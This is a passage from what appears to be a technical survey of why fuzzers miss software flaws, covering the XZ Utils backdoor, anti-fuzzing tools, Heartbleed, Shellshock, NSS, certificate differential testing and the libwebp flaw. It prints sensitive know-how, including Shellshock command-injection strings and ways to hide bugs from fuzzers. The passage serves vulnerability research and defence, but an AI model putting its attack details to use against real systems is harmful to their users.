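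Repairing the checksum can also make a real crash disappear. If the program later uses the stored checksum for something else, the corrected value may send it down a different path. A fuzzing build without the check also cannot reveal bugs in the check itself.

### Signatures

TaintScope can force its way past a digital signature check as it does with a checksum, but it cannot repair the file afterward. It can repair a checksum because the program computes the correct value itself, and anyone can do the same calculation. This is true even of MD5, a cryptographic hash that the antivirus program ClamAV used as a checksum for its database files. Creating a valid signature requires the signer's private key, and the program has only the matching public key, which can only confirm signatures.

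Wang and colleagues advise developers to turn off signature checks during testing because the code behind them may contain vulnerabilities. Exploiting such a bug usually requires the signing key, which an attacker could steal.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

In 2024, an attacker used a signature to keep everyone else out of a backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools with a library, liblzma, that many Linux systems use. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless patches to the project in late 2021. Other accounts, probably fakes, pressed its volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin, to hand over more control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

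Version 5.6.0, which Jia Tan released in February 2024, contained the backdoor. The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the usual server for remote logins on Linux. OpenSSH does not use liblzma itself, but Debian and several other distributions modify it in a way that loads the library. Once loaded, the backdoor replaced a function that OpenSSH uses to check signatures during a login.

The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda published a preliminary analysis of the trigger, which Patrakov (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, copied to a security mailing list. The attacker hid a command in the public key of a login certificate. The backdoor then applied several tests:

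1. It combined three numbers from the start of the hidden data, adding the third to the product of the other two. The result had to be between 0 and 3. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, calls this a form of magic number check.
2. It decrypted the command with a fixed key.
3. It verified a signature that only the holder of one particular private key could have made. The signature also covered the server's own key, so an eavesdropper could not replay the command against a different server.

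If the data passed, the server ran the command without requiring a login; otherwise, it carried on as usual. A constraint solver could satisfy the first test, and an analyst could copy the decryption key out of the backdoor, but neither could produce the signature. Valsorda therefore thought that nobody could write a reliable tool to detect infected servers over the network unless the backdoor itself had a bug. Even with the private key, a fuzzer would not have recorded a failure, because running a command does not crash the server.

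The idea of a backdoor with an improbable trigger is much older than the XZ backdoor. Cox's *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security* describes a 1974 report on the security of Multics, an early operating system. The report warned that someone could alter a harmless system call so that one very unlikely input gave access to the system's protected memory. Random testing would almost certainly miss that input, but a person could work it out by reading the altered code. In XZ, reading the code reveals only what kind of signature is required.

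### The change to OSS-Fuzz

Jia Tan twice changed the setup that OSS-Fuzz used to fuzz XZ Utils in 2023. In March, Jia Tan became OSS-Fuzz's main contact for XZ Utils and so received the bug reports. In July, Jia Tan turned off a feature called ifunc in the fuzzing builds, saying it was incompatible with AddressSanitizer. Ifunc lets a library choose between versions of a function when a program starts. XZ Utils had adopted it two weeks earlier to select the fastest checksum code, and the backdoor later used it to take control during startup.

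According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024), the second change was accepted so easily because a program automatically labeled it "ready to merge". The program applied the label because Jia Tan was a listed contact and had contributed to XZ Utils before. A Google engineer later pointed out that developers decide which parts of a project OSS-Fuzz tests.

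Lins and colleagues think the change helped the backdoor escape detection, while the *Timeline* allows that it may have been innocuous on its own. The way the backdoor got into the library supports the second view. Jia Tan hid the backdoor's code in two compressed test files, and the script that extracted it was only in the release archive, not in the project's repository. The script also stopped unless the build was for a Debian or RPM package and used the GNU compiler. OSS-Fuzz compiles code from the repository with a different compiler, so its builds would almost certainly not have contained the backdoor, whatever their settings. The change may still have helped hide the backdoor by keeping attention away from ifunc, which had real bugs. Gentoo users ran into crashes, apparently caused by one of these bugs, on the day version 5.6.0 came out.

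### How Freund noticed

Andres Freund, a database developer, came across the backdoor through its side effects. He disclosed it in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024), which describes logins that used a surprising amount of processor time on a test version of Debian. Even a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs.

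The backdoor caused the delay by searching the names of functions in memory for the one to replace. It did this whenever the server started a process to handle a connection, so Freund could notice the delay without the secret trigger. He recorded the processor's branches with the backdoor active and inactive, found where the two runs diverged, and examined that point in a debugger. The backdoor's author had tried to prevent such analysis by making the backdoor stay inactive if the program had the wrong name or if certain settings suggested that a person had started it by hand. The backdoor also seemed to detect some debuggers.

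Valgrind, which detects memory errors automatically, began reporting errors in the backdoor's code on Red Hat's systems more than three weeks before Freund discovered the backdoor. Nobody had yet asked what the code was for. Jia Tan committed a misleading fix, then committed altered test files that actually removed the errors, and released version 5.6.1.

*Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) later tested whether language models could detect the attack by comparing the compiled library from version 5.6.0 with an earlier, clean one. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini, described the functions that had changed, then used the descriptions to judge whether the changes were malicious. GPT-5 classed them as malicious from either model's descriptions, but GPT-5 mini did so only from GPT-5's. The attack was famous by 2025, so the models may have recognized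 it from their training data.

### Programs built to frustrate fuzzers

Developers can also add barriers to stop attackers from fuzzing their software. Two research groups presented tools for this in 2019. With both, the developer fuzzes an ordinary build in private and releases a protected build without source code.

Güler, Aschermann and colleagues (2019), in *AntiFuzz*, identified four things that fuzzers and related tools rely on, and attacked each of them:

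- **Coverage feedback.** The protected program uses a hash of the input to choose which of 10,000 useless functions to run. Nearly every input then reaches new edges, and the corpus fills with junk.
- **Visible crashes.** The program intercepts its own crashes and exits normally. It also crashes deliberately at the start and recovers, so if a fuzzer prevents it from intercepting crashes, every input appears to crash it.
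- **Speed.** In the experiments, the program paused for 750 milliseconds when it received a malformed input.
- **Solvable conditions.** Instead of comparing an input with a constant, the program compares their SHA-512 hashes. It also encrypts and decrypts the input before use, which makes it hard for a tool to follow individual bytes.

The remedies for magic values fail against a hash comparison. A solver cannot recover the constant from its hash, and copying the expected hash into the input does not help. Splitting the comparison does not help either, because an input whose hash has the right first byte is no closer to the right input than any other.

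Güler and colleagues first tried ordinary obfuscation, which scrambles a program to make it hard for people to read. All four fuzzing tools they ran on the scrambled program still found its planted crash. With every AntiFuzz protection on, none of eight tools found the crash in 100 hours, although each had needed at most a few minutes without protection. Fake coverage alone had no effect on zzuf, a blind fuzzer, and only hiding the crashes stopped it.

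When AntiFuzz protected eight programs from GNU binutils, the fuzzers typically lost 90 to 95 percent of their coverage. In half of the experiments, they reached less than 3 percent of the code they had reached without protection. AntiFuzz had almost no effect on normal running speed in a standard benchmark, but it added about 25 MB to each program.

*Fuzzification* (Jung, Hu and colleagues, 2019) uses measurements of which code ordinary files run to decide where to put barriers to fuzzing. The first of its three techniques, SpeedBump, adds delays to code that valid files rarely reach but fuzzers often do, such as error handling. BranchTrap adds jumps that depend on the input and fills AFL's 64 kB map with useless edges, so that real discoveries look like old ones. AntiHybrid copies data one bit at a time to confuse tools that track input bytes, and replaces simple comparisons with comparisons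 of CRC checksums. The table shows how much each technique reduced the number of new paths found in eight programs. QSYM is a hybrid fuzzer, like Driller.

| Protection | AFL | Honggfuzz | QSYM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SpeedBump | 66% | 44% | 59% |
| BranchTrap | 23% | 14% | 58% |
| AntiHybrid | 18% | 7% | 67% |
| All three | 74% | 61% | 80% |

With all three techniques, the fuzzers found 93 percent fewer distinct crashes in four binutils programs, and 67.5 percent fewer of the planted bugs in LAVA-M. The protection was weak on libjpeg, where AFL found only about 13 percent fewer paths. Jung and colleagues had limited how much the protection could slow normal use, and within that limit SpeedBump and BranchTrap could alter only nine blocks of libjpeg's code.

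An analyst can remove both kinds of protection. Güler and colleagues say that a person could strip out their prototype "rather easily", and recommend combining it with obfuscation. Jung and colleagues tied their added code to the program's own variables so that automatic tools could not just delete it. They expect manual analysis to defeat it eventually, though slowly and with mistakes. Neither tool fixes bugs, and both discourage outsiders who would have reported them. Güler and colleagues therefore advise projects that get useful reports from independent researchers not to use AntiFuzz.

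### What an attacker would need to know

Most of these barriers stop only a search that does not understand the program. An analyst can read a magic value in the code and calculate the right checksum as the program itself does. Delays, fake branches and hidden crashes hide nothing an attacker needs to exploit a bug, so an analyst can remove them or work around them.

A hashed constant can stop an analyst too, but only if it is long and secret. An analyst can find a short constant by trying every possible value, and can copy the standard opening of a file format from any valid file. Güler and colleagues note that a seed containing the right value can likewise get a symbolic execution engine past the comparison.

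Even someone who understands every instruction in a program cannot pass its signature check without the private key, which is not in the program. Such a check prevented everyone but the attacker from using the XZ backdoor. Freund still found the backdoor, and Debian withdrew the infected version on the day he reported it.

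## Untested code and silent failures: GStreamer, Heartbleed and Shellshock

Many flaws survive years of fuzzing even though no checksum or signature check blocks the fuzzer's inputs. Sometimes no harness runs the faulty code, or none gives it the kind of input that makes it fail. In other cases, the program does something wrong without crashing, so the fuzzer records no failure.

### GStreamer, Poppler and Exiv2

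GStreamer is the library that plays audio and video on the GNOME desktop. Ubuntu also uses it to make thumbnails when someone opens a folder, so GStreamer can process a malicious file before anyone plays it. In December 2024, Antonio Morales of GitHub Security Lab found 29 vulnerabilities in GStreamer, several of them high-risk, although the project had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years.

In GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, Morales attributes GStreamer's surviving bugs to low coverage. The project had two active harnesses, which reached about 19 percent of its code, so seven years of fuzzing revealed nothing about the rest. By comparison, OpenSSL, the widely used encryption library, had 139 harnesses, and coverage of the compression library bzip2 was 93 percent.

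Even a figure like 19 percent can overstate coverage. Görz, Schilling and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* that compilers usually drop code that no harness can reach before OSS-Fuzz measures coverage, so the percentage is a share of only the code that remains.

Poppler, Ubuntu's usual library for displaying PDF files, looked much better, with 16 harnesses and about 60 percent coverage. But it relies on other libraries for fonts, drawing and images, and their low coverage suggests that OSS-Fuzz compiled them without coverage instrumentation. If so, the fuzzer got no feedback from those libraries and searched them without guidance, as Miller's did.

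Another library, DjVuLibre, was missing from the build altogether. Evince, a document viewer that uses Poppler, includes DjVuLibre by default to open DjVu files, a format for scanned documents that was popular around 2000. Morales found a critical vulnerability in the library, and a colleague, Kevin Backhouse, turned it into an attack that takes over a machine when the victim opens one file. Poppler's coverage figure did not reflect this risk because it excluded DjVuLibre.

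Exiv2 reads and writes the metadata in image files. Backhouse helped add it to OSS-Fuzz in 2021, and fuzzing then exposed several vulnerabilities. More than three years later, researchers reported new ones in the code that writes metadata. People who fuzz media libraries tend to concentrate on the code that reads files, because it handles hostile files first. But a server that converts images or makes thumbnails may also run the writing code on an untrusted file.

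Morales aims for more than 90 percent coverage before turning on sanitizers. Getting there usually takes new harnesses, new seeds and deliberate faults, such as making a memory request fail so that the program runs its error handling. TaintScope found a double release of memory in an error handler of this kind in wxWidgets. Morales also thinks that some developers assume their project is protected once it joins OSS-Fuzz and stop checking, even when it no longer compiles there and nobody is fuzzing it.

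### The NSS signature flaw

In 2021, Tavis Ormandy of Google's Project Zero found a flaw in Network Security Services (NSS), Mozilla's encryption library, that high coverage alone would not have exposed. Among other things, NSS checks certificates, which tie a name, such as a website's, to a public key. An authority signs each certificate to vouch for that link.

Before verifying a signature, NSS copied it into a buffer of 2,048 bytes. Simplified, the code for one type of signature was:

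```c
if (sig->len != key_length)
    return FAILURE;
memcpy(cx->buffer, sig->data, sig->len);
```

The first line makes sure that the signature is as long as the key requires. But the key comes from the same untrusted certificate, and nothing checks that either fits the buffer. `read_note` has the same mistake. A signature longer than the buffer overwrites the data that follows, including a pointer NSS uses to find the functions it calls next. The signature doesn't have to be valid, because NSS copies it before verifying it.

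Mozilla's developers had added the original code in 2003, and a reorganization of the code in 2012 made the error exploitable. They repeated the mistake in 2017 when they added another signature type. Mozilla (2021) rated the flaw critical. It threatened email clients and PDF viewers that use NSS to verify signatures, such as Thunderbird and Evince, but did not affect Firefox.

NSS was one of the first projects in OSS-Fuzz. Mozilla also fuzzed it separately, and Google did so for as long as Chrome used it. A commercial tool that looks for errors in source code had monitored NSS since at least 2008. Ormandy (2021) gives three reasons why the fuzzing failed:

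- **The harnesses tested parts in isolation.** One of them fed random bytes to the decoder for certificate data, then threw the decoded objects away. It may well have produced an oversized key, but it never used a key to verify a signature.
- **The inputs had a size limit.** Mozilla's setup allowed at most 10,000 bytes, although NSS itself has no such limit.
- **The coverage report combined all the harnesses.** Another harness did run the code that verifies certificates, but always with the same built-in certificates, because it was meant to test network messages. The faulty code therefore appeared well covered.

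The first and third reasons seem more important than the size limit. Ormandy's demonstration uses a 16,608-bit (2,076-byte) key and a signature of the same length, and both fit easily into a certificate of less than 10,000 bytes. A harness that verified signatures with the keys it decoded could have triggered the overflow within the limit.

Ormandy found the flaw with an experimental fuzzer. It recorded which functions were active at each point, not just which edges a run took, and it split certificates into their component records and recombined them. But he doubts the new methods were necessary and sees no reason why basic fuzzing could not have found the flaw earlier. He therefore recommends simple fixes: using the decoded objects, reporting coverage for each harness separately, and raising the limit to 16,777,215 bytes, the largest certificate that a server can send when it sets up an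 encrypted connection.

### Limits on size and time

Fuzzers limit the size of inputs because long ones are slow, and AFL's limit is 1 MB. A flaw in the XML library libxml2, CVE-2022-40303, is triggered only by an input of more than 2 GB, which makes a count too large for the integer that holds it. Running 10,000 such inputs a second would mean generating 20 terabytes of data a second. OSS-Fuzz also gives each fuzzing process about 2 GB of memory, so the input alone would exceed the limit.

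Time limits hide other flaws, such as one Backhouse found in Poppler's reference counts. A reference count records how many parts of a program are using an object, so that the program can release the object's memory when the count reaches zero. Poppler stored the count as a 32-bit number. If a file makes Poppler add about 4.3 billion references, the count wraps around to zero, and Poppler can release memory that is still in use. Backhouse's test file took 12 hours to trigger the flaw.

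In those 12 hours, a fast fuzzer could run more than 400 million ordinary inputs. Many fuzzers stop a run after a few milliseconds, and even libFuzzer's default limit of 20 minutes is only 1/36 of the time needed. Coverage feedback doesn't help. AFL puts every hit count from 128 upward into the same bucket, so it doesn't register a file that adds a million references as any closer to the overflow than one that adds 200.

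A 12-hour attack is hardly practical, but Morales points out that many other flaws take at least a few seconds to appear, which is too long for most fuzzing setups. Morales knows of no effective way to fuzz for flaws that need huge inputs or long runs, and instead suggests automatic analysis of the source code, symbolic execution or reading the code.

### How harnesses age

A harness that once worked well can become less effective as developers change the program it tests. Görz and colleagues studied how often this happens, using OSS-Fuzz data from 2016 to 2024 on 342 C and C++ projects and 9,609 versions of their harnesses.

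On average, coverage fell only slightly when nobody updated the harnesses, and the number of bugs found per changed line of code stayed about the same. But about 5 percent of harnesses lost more than 5 percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update. The comparison leaves out harness versions that stopped compiling. For the projects in the study, 18 percent of the daily coverage reports were missing, mostly because of broken builds.

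Updating a harness usually led to a burst of newly discovered bugs in the following days, even though coverage hardly changed. Projects that updated their harnesses more often also found more bugs, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Part of this correlation may be an artifact, since the researchers divided both the updates and the bugs by the number of changed lines.

Görz and colleagues examined 322 cases by hand, most of them lasting drops in coverage of at least 5 percent.

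| Main cause | Cases |
|---|---:|
| Faulty coverage measurement or a very small corpus | 158 |
| New or changed code in the project | 71 |
| Code from other libraries added to the report | 47 |
| Some harnesses no longer compiled | 27 |
| Other or unclear | 19 |

Many of these drops came from how coverage was measured, not from worse fuzzing. When a coverage measurement ran out of time or memory, OSS-Fuzz recorded the partial result as if it were complete. Coverage of one 255-line project fell by 93 percentage points because its report began to include 42,000 lines from two other libraries.

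Fuzzing of curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, was ineffective for about a year from late 2022 because OpenSSL, which curl needs, no longer compiled in the fuzzing setup. A few of curl's harnesses still compiled, so OSS-Fuzz did not report a failed build. The curl project seems to have learned of the problem from a security review in 2024.

Görz and colleagues have since added warnings for disappearing harnesses and sudden drops in coverage to Fuzz Introspector, which monitors OSS-Fuzz projects. By the end of July 2025, 38 of the 179 projects it could analyze had at least one warning. Consistently low coverage is a more common problem. Of 1,957 harnesses, 1,665 reached less than 30 percent of the code they should have been able to reach. Only about a third of the projects in the main study had more than 50 percent coverage, although Google pays rewards for passing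 that mark.

People still write most harnesses by hand, but Google has begun using language models to generate some for OSS-Fuzz. Morales has built an AI-based tool for raising coverage, and hopes that AI agents will soon take over finding uncovered code and writing harnesses for it. Görz and colleagues would like automatic tools to maintain existing harnesses as well, which might have prevented curl's lost year. A generated harness can still repeat the NSS mistake of decoding an object and never using it. Generating harnesses also doesn't change what the fuzzer recognizes as a failure.

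### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL's handling of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. It entered OpenSSL in version 1.0.1, released in March 2012, and became public on April 7, 2014. A TLS extension called heartbeat lets one computer check that the other is still there. The first sends a short message that contains some data and a two-byte number giving the length of the data. The second sends the same data back. OpenSSL did this in roughly the following way:

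```c
size_t len = (in[1] << 8) | in[2];
uint8_t *reply = malloc(3 + len);
memcpy(reply + 3, in + 3, len);
```

The code uses the length given in the message without checking it. If a message contains one byte of data but gives the length as 32,768, the server copies that byte and the next 32,767 bytes of its own memory into the reply. That memory can contain other users' passwords or the server's private key. An attacker can repeat the request as often as they like.

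The server usually doesn't crash. It has reserved enough room for the whole reply, so it writes nothing outside its buffer. The extra bytes it reads normally come from the program's own memory, so the operating system allows the read. A fuzzer that detects only crashes could send the attack and record an ordinary run.

Neel Mehta of Google found Heartbleed first. The security company Codenomicon found it independently, using a fuzzer built for the TLS protocol. A year later, the journalist and security researcher Hanno Böck tested whether a general-purpose fuzzer could also have found it (*How Heartbleed could've been found*, 2015).

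AFL could supply input only as files, while TLS runs over a network. Böck therefore wrote a small program in which an OpenSSL client and an OpenSSL server set up a connection by passing data to each other in memory. The program saves each message as a file and can replace any message with a file from AFL. Böck used the client's first message as the seed, compiled the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL with AddressSanitizer, and started AFL. About six hours later, AddressSanitizer reported that the heartbeat function had tried to read 32,768 bytes from a 17,736-byte block.

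The seed was a connection setup message, which is very similar to a heartbeat message. The first byte of a TLS record gives its type, which is 22 for setup messages and 24 for heartbeats. AFL routinely adds small numbers to each byte, so it can easily turn 22 into 24. The byte that marks a client's first message also marks a heartbeat request, and the next two bytes, which are usually zero or nearly so, become the heartbeat's length. Flipping the highest bit of a zero length gives 32,768. AFL therefore probably needed only two small changes. The first would have reached new code, so AFL would have saved the result.

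Böck had tried not to use any knowledge of where the flaw was, but hindsight is hard to rule out in a test like this. Someone in 2012 would also have had worse tools. AFL did not exist yet, and early versions were difficult to combine with AddressSanitizer. Still, Kostya Serebryany, a developer of libFuzzer, reproduced the result even faster with that fuzzer.

After the result came out, Zalewski (2015) asked on a security mailing list why nobody had run AFL this way before, and whether it had been too hard to set up. Arnold (2015) replied that storing TLS messages as files was clever but would not work for much more than the opening exchanges of a few protocols. Heartbleed involved both an untested input, which Böck's program allowed AFL to reach, and a silent failure, which AddressSanitizer made detectable.

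### Shellshock

AddressSanitizer can only help if a flaw involves a memory error. Shellshock, which Stéphane Chazelas discovered in September 2014, did not. It was a flaw in Bash, the usual command shell on Linux. Bash can pass a function to another copy of itself through an environment variable, a named piece of text that a program hands to the programs it starts. If a variable's value began with `() {`, Bash read it as a function definition when it started. But it did not stop at the end of the function. Given the following value, it stored an empty function and then ran the `echo` command:

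```text
() { :; }; echo hello
```

Some web servers put parts of each request, such as cookies, into environment variables before starting a script. If that script used Bash, anyone who could send a request to the server could run commands on it.

No memory error occurs in this attack. Bash runs the command correctly and exits normally, so Miller's oracle would have classed the run as a success and AddressSanitizer would have reported nothing. The same command would be harmless in an ordinary script. It is an attack only because the text came from a stranger, and a fuzzer has no information about where text is supposed to come from. Bash's developers had not expected the parser to receive hostile text, so they had little reason to fuzz environment variables.

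The first official patch, on September 24, made Bash stop at the end of the function. Strangers could still send text to a large parser that nobody had designed to handle untrusted input, and researchers immediately began looking for other errors. Ormandy found a way to make Bash create a file, and Florian Weimer and Todd Sabin found two errors in the handling of arrays.

Zalewski used AFL, with a small wrapper that put each input into an environment variable and started Bash. The seed was a short function definition:

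```text
() { foo() { foo; }; >bar; }
```

Zalewski (2014) reports in *the other bash RCEs* that AFL ran for a couple of hours on a single processor core. It found two new vulnerabilities and three of the four already known. It derived about 1,000 other test cases from one seed.

The first new vulnerability, CVE-2014-6277, was a memory error. Bash used a pointer that it had never set, and an attacker could often control the value left in that place. This made Bash crash, so AFL could detect it in the usual way. The second, CVE-2014-6278, allowed an attacker to run commands directly, as in the original flaw. It used this odd sequence:

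```text
() { _; } >_[$($())] { echo hi mom; id; }
```

Zalewski was not sure at first why this worked. Finding such flaws requires an oracle that detects when Bash runs something it should only store. Zalewski's seed contains `>bar`, which creates an empty file called "bar" if Bash executes it, so someone repeating the experiment can watch the working directory for new files. This method misses any command that leaves no file behind, but it can expose a flaw that causes no crash.

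Weimer's patch dealt with the larger problem by changing which variables Bash treats as functions. The variable's name must also follow a special pattern, and the text of a web request normally cannot control the name. Parser bugs remained, but attackers could no longer reach them in the usual ways. Zalewski published the details of the two new flaws on October 1, after the main Linux distributions had adopted the patch.

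### Comparing implementations

A test for unwanted files works for Bash, but many logic flaws produce only a wrong answer. For example, a program that checks certificates may accept one it should reject. Detecting this automatically would require an oracle that gives the right answer for every certificate, which is about as difficult to write as a correct checking program. Software testers call this the oracle problem.

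One solution is differential testing, which gives the same input to several programs that should behave alike and looks for differences. Brubaker, Jana and colleagues applied this to certificate checking in *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*. They collected 243,246 real certificates by scanning the internet, then combined randomly chosen parts of them into artificial certificates called frankencerts.

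Each frankencert takes most of its fields from different real certificates and includes up to ten extensions, which specify details such as what the certificate may be used for. The generator gives it a new key and a proper signature from a test authority that all the programs trust. Without a consistent chain of signatures, every program would reject the certificate before examining the rest. The result is well-formed but often breaks the rules, for example by allowing a key to sign software but not to identify a website.

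Brubaker and colleagues gave 8,127,600 frankencerts to certificate-checking libraries that included OpenSSL, NSS and GnuTLS. They grouped the certificates by the combination of results from the libraries. For example, if one library accepted a certificate (0), a second rejected it with error 34 and a third rejected it with error 1, it went into the group 0-34-1. The libraries disagreed on 62,022 certificates, which fell into 208 groups. After reading the source code, the researchers traced these disagreements to 15 underlying causes.

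Several were serious. MatrixSSL, a library for embedded devices, contained a check much like this one:

```c
if (version > 1 && !is_authority)
    reject();
```

The check should prevent the owner of an ordinary website's certificate from issuing certificates for other sites. But certificate versions are numbered from zero in the file, so version 1 is stored as 0 and version 3 as 2. MatrixSSL therefore skipped the check for versions 1 and 2. Anyone with a valid version 1 certificate could impersonate any website to a program that used MatrixSSL. GnuTLS had a similar flaw, because its programmers had confused two settings with nearly identical names.

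Four libraries did not check whether a certificate was meant for identifying a server, so an attacker who stole a company's key for signing software could use it to impersonate the company's website. None of these mistakes causes a crash, and most of the problems the researchers list did not show up with any of the real certificates they collected.

When programs disagree, a person still has to work out which is wrong, if any. Some differences were harmless because the standard leaves the choice open. The majority can also be wrong. In one case, most of the libraries rejected a chain of certificates that the standard permits. Only GnuTLS and MatrixSSL accepted it, and MatrixSSL did so because it ignored the relevant restriction altogether.

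Brubaker and colleagues list several kinds of error that their method misses. If all the libraries share a mistake, their results match and the test does not detect it. The generator produces only well-formed certificates, so it missed a flaw in GnuTLS that malformed ones trigger. The method also does not test code for extensions absent from the collected certificates. The researchers had planned to include another library, cryptlib, in the comparison, but discovered that it did not verify chains of certificates at all. A comment in its source code explained that most users outside web browsing did not buy certificates from commercial authorities.

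The frankencert generator also chose certificates inefficiently, because it had no feedback about which code they exercised. Chen and Su added coverage feedback in *Guided Differential Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*. Their tool, mucert, starts with a set of real certificates and changes one at a time. It always accepts a change if the set still covers at least as much code. If coverage falls, it accepts the change with a probability that shrinks as the loss grows. With their example settings, a drop from 7,200 lines to 7,180 is accepted 52 percent of the time, and a drop to 7,170 is accepted 37 percent of the time. This lets the search move on when no single change would increase coverage.

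One thousand certificates from mucert produced three times as many distinct disagreements between libraries as the 8 million frankencerts, and 200 covered more code than 100,000 frankencerts. Coverage feedback made the search far more efficient, but mucert still detected errors by comparing libraries, so it too would have missed an error common to all of them.

### Asserting a property

When there is no second implementation, a tester can state a rule that every correct result must obey. Böck's Fuzzing Project gives an example from OpenSSL, whose function for squaring very large numbers once returned wrong results. Squaring a number should give the same answer as multiplying it by itself, so the harness can compare the two:

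```c
if (!equal(square(a), multiply(a, a)))
    abort();
```

If the answers differ, the harness deliberately crashes so that an ordinary fuzzer such as AFL can detect the error. Böck found an error in BN_mod_exp, OpenSSL's function for raising a number to a power and taking the remainder, in the same way, by comparing its results with those of another library, libgcrypt. Since this function takes several numbers, the harness used the first two bytes of each input to decide where to split the rest.

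The squaring rule would miss an error in a routine that both `square` and `multiply` use if the error made both answers wrong in the same way. It would also accept matching answers even if the program later used the number incorrectly. Other rules are just as narrow but can be very effective when they fit the flaw. For example, a heartbeat reply should never be longer than the request, and a harness that checked this could have detected Heartbleed without AddressSanitizer, if someone had thought to include the rule.

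## The WebP flaw of 2023: covered code, unreached state

A fuzzer can run a faulty line for years without giving it the values that make it fail, even when a crash would be easy to detect. Morales gives a small example in the GitHub article on bugs that survive fuzzing. A web server calculates a size with the line below, in which `FRAME_SIZE` is 2,156:

```c
size = content_length / (FRAME_SIZE * 2 - padding);
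```

In Morales's example, the client chooses the padding, and a value of exactly 4,312 makes the program divide by zero, so anyone can crash the server with one request. The line counts as fully covered after the first run, but the fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times and found nothing wrong.

A fast fuzzer makes 1,910 runs in under a second, so the example shows the problem but not how hard it can be. If the padding field had 16 bits, a fuzzer trying 10,000 random values a second would hit 4,312 in about seven seconds on average, but a 32-bit field would be as hard to guess as a four-byte magic value. In both cases the fuzzer would have to find the value by chance, because a run with a padding of 4,311 covers the same edges as a run with a padding of 0.

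### Value coverage and its cost

Morales's remedy is value coverage, which records what values a variable has taken as well as what code has run. In his simplest version, the tester adds a function that sorts the padding into ranges with nested `if` statements. Each range then has its own edges, which an ordinary fuzzer already tracks.

Giving every value of a 32-bit variable its own branch would create 4.3 billion branches, so Morales groups values into buckets. If each bucket is twice as wide as the one before (1, 2–3, 4–7 and so on), only 33 are needed, including one for zero. Once the fuzzer has saved an input with a padding between 4,096 and 8,191, it has to guess only the last 12 bits, which takes about 4,096 tries.

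Even so, the extra inputs take up the fuzzer's time, so Morales applies value coverage only to variables that the input controls directly and that affect critical operations. Choosing them takes experience. libFuzzer has an automatic version, value profile, which counts how many bits differ between the two sides of each comparison and treats a new count as new coverage. According to LLVM, this can halve the fuzzer's speed and make the corpus several times as large. CmpLog would not help with the division, because the program never compares the padding with anything. Morales expects value profile to work if the compiler also records the values used in divisions.

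A test on real flaws suggests that the competition for time matters a great deal. Magma is a set of real programs into which researchers have put back known bugs. It records separately whether a fuzzer reaches a bug, by running the faulty code, and whether it triggers the bug, by meeting the condition for failure (*The Impact of Magma*, 2026). In *AIJon*, Vadayath, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran AFL++ on Magma ten times for 24 hours each. AFL++ reached 72 of the 138 bugs in at least half of the runs, but triggered only 38.

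Vadayath and colleagues then had a language model add annotations that report the values of important variables to the fuzzer. In the original version of this method, called IJON, human experts wrote the annotations. One of its standard examples is a program that moves a player through a maze. Coverage is the same whether the player is at the start or one step from the exit, but with an annotation that reports the player's position, the fuzzer counts each new square as progress. With hand-written annotations, IJON had found ten flaws in the Cyber Grand Challenge programs that AFL, Redqueen and T-Fuzz had missed.

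On Magma, the annotated version triggered 34 bugs, four fewer than plain AFL++. It was faster on 16 of these and slower on 18. The language model probably did not cause the shortfall, since the researchers' own annotations gave a similar result of 37 bugs. Both sets of annotations also had an advantage that no real tester has, because they were written with knowledge of where each bug was and what triggered it.

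The annotations often drew the fuzzer to the wrong place. In OpenSSL, the version with hand-written annotations ran the code containing one bug more than a billion times, while plain AFL++ ran it about 18 million times. It ran the code containing another bug half as often as AFL++ did and took hours longer to trigger that bug. In the image library LibTIFF, it reached one bug 4 million times before triggering it, and about 60 million more times afterward. Annotating one bug at a time did not reliably solve the problem.

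### A flaw used to attack iPhones

In early September 2023, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, discovered an attack on the iPhone of an employee of a civil society organization in Washington. The attack arrived through iMessage and required no action from the victim. Citizen Lab attributed it to Pegasus, spyware made by NSO Group.

On September 6, 2023, Apple reported a vulnerability in libwebp, Google's library for the WebP image format. The flaw, CVE-2023-4863, affected Chrome, Firefox and many other programs. Ben Hawkes, who had helped explain AFL's CDATA result, analyzed it later that month in Isosceles' *The WebP 0day* and thought it was probably the one used in the BLASTPASS attack on iMessage. In *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit*, Beer (2025) confirmed this from captured attack files.

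OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing libwebp before the attack, and Hawkes found that its coverage of the affected part of the format was extensive. The harnesses and sanitizer were also adequate. In SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities*, a file that triggers the flaw crashed two of libwebp's seven harnesses with an AddressSanitizer report. Firefox's own fuzzer could also detect the flaw when given such a file, according to Mozilla's *Out-of-bounds write in BuildHuffmanTable*, but none of these fuzzers had ever generated one.

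### Huffman codes and lookup tables

The flaw is in the decoder for lossless WebP images, which preserve every pixel exactly. To save space, the format uses Huffman coding, which gives common values short codes and rare values long ones. A code for four symbols might look like this:

| Symbol | Code | Length in bits | Matching entries in a 3-bit table |
|---|---|---:|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 000, 001, 010, 011 |
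| B | 10 | 2 | 100, 101 |
| C | 110 | 3 | 110 |
| D | 111 | 3 | 111 |

No code is the beginning of another, so the decoder always knows where one ends. Using a lookup table is faster than reading the bits one at a time. The decoder looks up the next three bits in the table and finds both the symbol and the number of bits to consume. The image file stores only the length of each code, and the decoder can work out the codes and build the table from these lengths.

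The code lengths must fill the table exactly. Here the four symbols fill 4, 2, 1 and 1 of the eight entries. If the file omitted D, the entry 111 would have no symbol and the code would be incomplete.

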